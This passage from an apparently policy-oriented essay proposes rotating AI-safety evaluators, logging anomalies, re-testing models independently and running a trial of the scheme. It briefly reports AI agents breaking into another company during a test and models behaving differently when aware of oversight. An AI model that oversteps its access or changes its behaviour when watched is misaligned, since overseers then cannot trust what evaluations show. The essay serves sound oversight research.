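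The fifth condition is the hardest for outsiders to meet. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat an evaluator's own work, and everything an unreleased model wrote, as confidential, and they require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing. Newer agreements are looser. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A successor who found the March runs could therefore report them to that committee even if she couldn't publish them.

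The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so developers do not pay for its work, but it still depends on them to grant access voluntarily. It could alternate with METR, as state and federal bank examiners do with each other, but alternation alone did not make the state examiners strict.

### Automated graders

People cannot read every transcript, so evaluators often have another language model score the transcripts or look for anomalies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, three researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one researcher found the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

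An automated grader meets some of the conditions easily. An evaluator can replace it on any date, run the new grader on the same transcripts, and record which version produced each score. But a grader has no salary or reputation to lose, so the fourth condition cannot hold, and scheduled replacement cannot discipline graders through career concerns.

A later grader may still catch what an earlier one missed. How much it catches depends on whether the two make different mistakes, and two versions of one model may well overlook the same things. An evaluator can test for this overlap by planting known anomalies and counting how many both graders miss.

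Telling an AI grader that someone will check its scores might change those scores. Apollo Research mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they showed awareness of evaluation or oversight. If a warning did make a grader more accurate, the effect would come from how that model responds to instructions, and it could disappear in the next version. The person who chooses the grader and writes its instructions is the one with a career incentive. If she has to sign a statement of the grader's error rate, her successor can check the figure.

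### What the corrected benchmarks show

Later reviewers have found serious faults in two well-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, and the unaudited problems may include more. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

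FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Both cases show the value of a second check, but neither involved a handover, because OpenAI had itself released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and Epoch corrected its own benchmark. They also don't show whether expecting another check made the people who first checked the problems work harder or admit more. Testing that would require comparing them with similar people who expected no second check. The original checkers may also not have noticed the faults at all.

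SWE-bench Verified gives some reason to doubt that scheduled handover would discipline reviewers. It was public from the start, so its makers must have known that thousands of programmers could examine it, yet its faults lasted for about eighteen months. There might have been more faults if its makers had not known it could be examined.

### Obstacles to a useful handover

A successor can re-run a predecessor's test only if the tested model still exists. Developers replace models every few months, so the files passed on at a yearly handover would often describe a model that nobody can use any more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company long before release. If so, developers would need to keep versions from the middle of training as well as the released one.

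Even a successor who has the model may not reproduce the behaviour by repeating the test. In the example, it appeared in three of 400 runs. If that is its true rate, a successor who runs the test 100 times has only a 53% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who runs it 400 times has a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce the behaviour therefore does not clear the reviewer, and for rare behaviour the saved transcripts matter more than the saved model.

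The tests change as well. A score on FrontierMath's old 50 problems isn't directly comparable to a score on the new 43. The software around the model also affects the result, because it determines which tools the model has and how it recovers from mistakes. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe this set-up in their reports. A reviewer whose successor gets a different result can blame the set-up unless she has to hand it over with the file.

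Staff mobility can weaken the penalties. If a reviewer leaves for another company before the handover, she and her new employer may never hear what her successor found. If she hopes to work for the developer next, she has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so the company has recognised the problem. A developer can also try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down.

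The pool of evaluators is also very small. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped to investigate incidents at each. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes comments from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected to Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators with bank examiners. He said that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose members rotate, while METR had sent six people. In a field this small, a successor has probably worked with her predecessor or may need a job from her one day, so reviewers could easily maintain a custom of not exposing one another.

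### A handover design

A workable scheme might start with six reviewers at one developer, each responsible for the file on one subject, such as cyber attacks or attempts to evade monitoring. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration.

Whenever the reviewers publish a report, the developer keeps the model, the test software and all transcripts, including those from dropped runs, for eighteen months. Reviewers can use the stored model on the developer's premises but cannot copy it. The same store would also hold the versions from training that the tests covered.

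**A dated anomaly log** records what happened, in which run, how the reviewer explained it and who agreed. Nobody can delete an entry, only add to it. A reviewer who drops a run has to log the reason, so the three March runs would appear with the words "fault in the set-up". If she changes her mind in June, she adds a correction. A correction she makes before the handover does not count in her appraisal, unless she falsified the original entry. An error her successor exposes does count, and the finding goes to her next manager.

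Every six months, on a date known in advance, a lottery determines which three of the six files change hands. All six reviewers have to prepare, but only half the files lose the person who knows them. The Argentine evidence supports this form of randomised rotation over surprise moves.

The successor is also chosen by lot, from qualified people who have not written reports with the incumbent. She shadows the incumbent for two weeks, but writes down her doubts about the file before hearing the incumbent's explanations, so that she doesn't simply learn to accept them.

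For independent re-testing, one of the three files that stay is chosen at random and given to a reviewer from another organisation. She repeats a random sample of the tests and reads a random sample of the transcripts, with extra weight on dropped runs. She won't take over any files and isn't competing for anything, so she provides some of the outside inspection that seemed to matter more to American auditors than a colleague's review.

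Findings go to the board committee and to the head of the evaluator's own organisation. The developer may redact technical details from the public version, but not the number of errors or their seriousness.

Suppose that a successor or re-tester finds and can prove half of what a reviewer has hidden. The reviewer has a one in two chance of losing the file and, if she keeps it, a one in three chance of an outside re-test. Her risk of exposure is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ × ½, or one in three. If she suffers nothing when she escapes exposure, she will confess only if exposure would be more than three times as bad for her as confession. In the estimates from the Argentine bank, this ratio is between 2.3 and 4.5, so the scheme could fail at the lower figure. Moving four files each time and re-testing one of the other two would raise the risk to about 42% and lower the necessary ratio to 2.4.

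### What the scheme would cost

If two people overlap for two weeks at each handover, each handover takes four weeks of working time. Three files changing hands twice a year would therefore take 24 weeks, and two outside re-tests of three weeks each would bring the total to 30. Six people working 46 weeks a year supply 276 weeks, so the scheme would use about 11% of the team's time. That figure doesn't include the time lost because people work more slowly when they are new to a file.

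The developer would also pay for storage and for the computing power to run old models. It may worry more about security, because preserving more models and letting more people read transcripts increases the risk of theft and leaks. A developer with secret training methods will resist giving a second organisation access.

The scheme could also distort the reviewers' work. A reviewer who may lose her file in two months has less reason to begin a difficult investigation that will take four, just as officers at the Indian bank took less care over loans that would outlast their postings. The lottery weakens this effect by giving her an even chance of staying, but does not remove it. She may also fill the log with trivial anomalies so that nobody can accuse her of leaving anything out. Her successor would have more to read and might miss the three runs that matter, so the appraisal should also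 count false alarms.

### A trial

No published study appears to have tested directly whether people who review AI models report more when they expect a successor to inspect their files. The lottery in the scheme above would not test this either, because all six reviewers would face the same odds beforehand and there would be nobody to compare them with. It would show only how much new information came out after a change of reviewer.

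A proper test has to vary how strongly reviewers expect a successor to check their files. Each participant could receive an archive of transcripts from a retired model, look through it briefly, and sign a verdict on whether the model was safe, with a bonus if the verdict stood. More transcripts would then arrive, including ten anomalies that a panel of experts had already confirmed and that counted against most early verdicts. A participant who reported them would risk losing her bonus, much as a loan officer can hurt herself by admitting that she made a bad loan.

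All participants would expect to leave the file. A random half would also expect a successor to read the archive, and would expect to lose pay for anything she exposed. The other half would hear that the archive was closing. Making a correction before leaving would cost both groups the same small amount, much less than exposure would. The outcome would be the share of known anomalies that each group reported before leaving.

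The size of the trial depends on four assumptions. Reviewers in the comparison group report 30% of the known anomalies. The expected successor raises this to 45%. The researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it does. If every case were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15²,

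or about 160 cases.

Each reviewer's ten cases are not independent, because careful reviewers will report more of their anomalies than careless ones. A fifth assumption is that the correlation between one reviewer's cases is 0.1. The number of cases needed per group then rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, to 304. At ten cases each, this requires 31 reviewers per group, or 62 in all.

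None of these inputs comes from data on AI reviewers, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Assumption changed | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 24 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 45 |
| Five anomalies per reviewer instead of ten | 45 |
| Twenty anomalies per reviewer | 24 |
| A rise to 40% instead of 45% | 68 |

A pilot with a dozen people would give a rough estimate of the comparison group's reporting rate but would be too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

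A rise in the share of anomalies reported from 30% to 45% could reflect more candour or more effort. If reviewers notice 60% of the anomalies and report half of those, they report 30% overall. That share rises to 45% if they become more candid and report three-quarters of what they notice, or if they work harder and notice 90% but still report half. The software should therefore record which transcripts each reviewer opened and what they marked in their private notes. The archive should also contain harmless oddities, to show whether expecting a successor makes reviewers report everything.

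If each person took two weeks, the trial would take 124 weeks of work, or nearly three years for one person. Recruiting the reviewers would be harder than paying them, because 62 is more than ten times the size of the team that Apollo is sending to OpenAI. Most participants would therefore have to be software testers, security analysts or graduate students. They could lose a bonus, but their next employer would never hear what a successor had found in their files.
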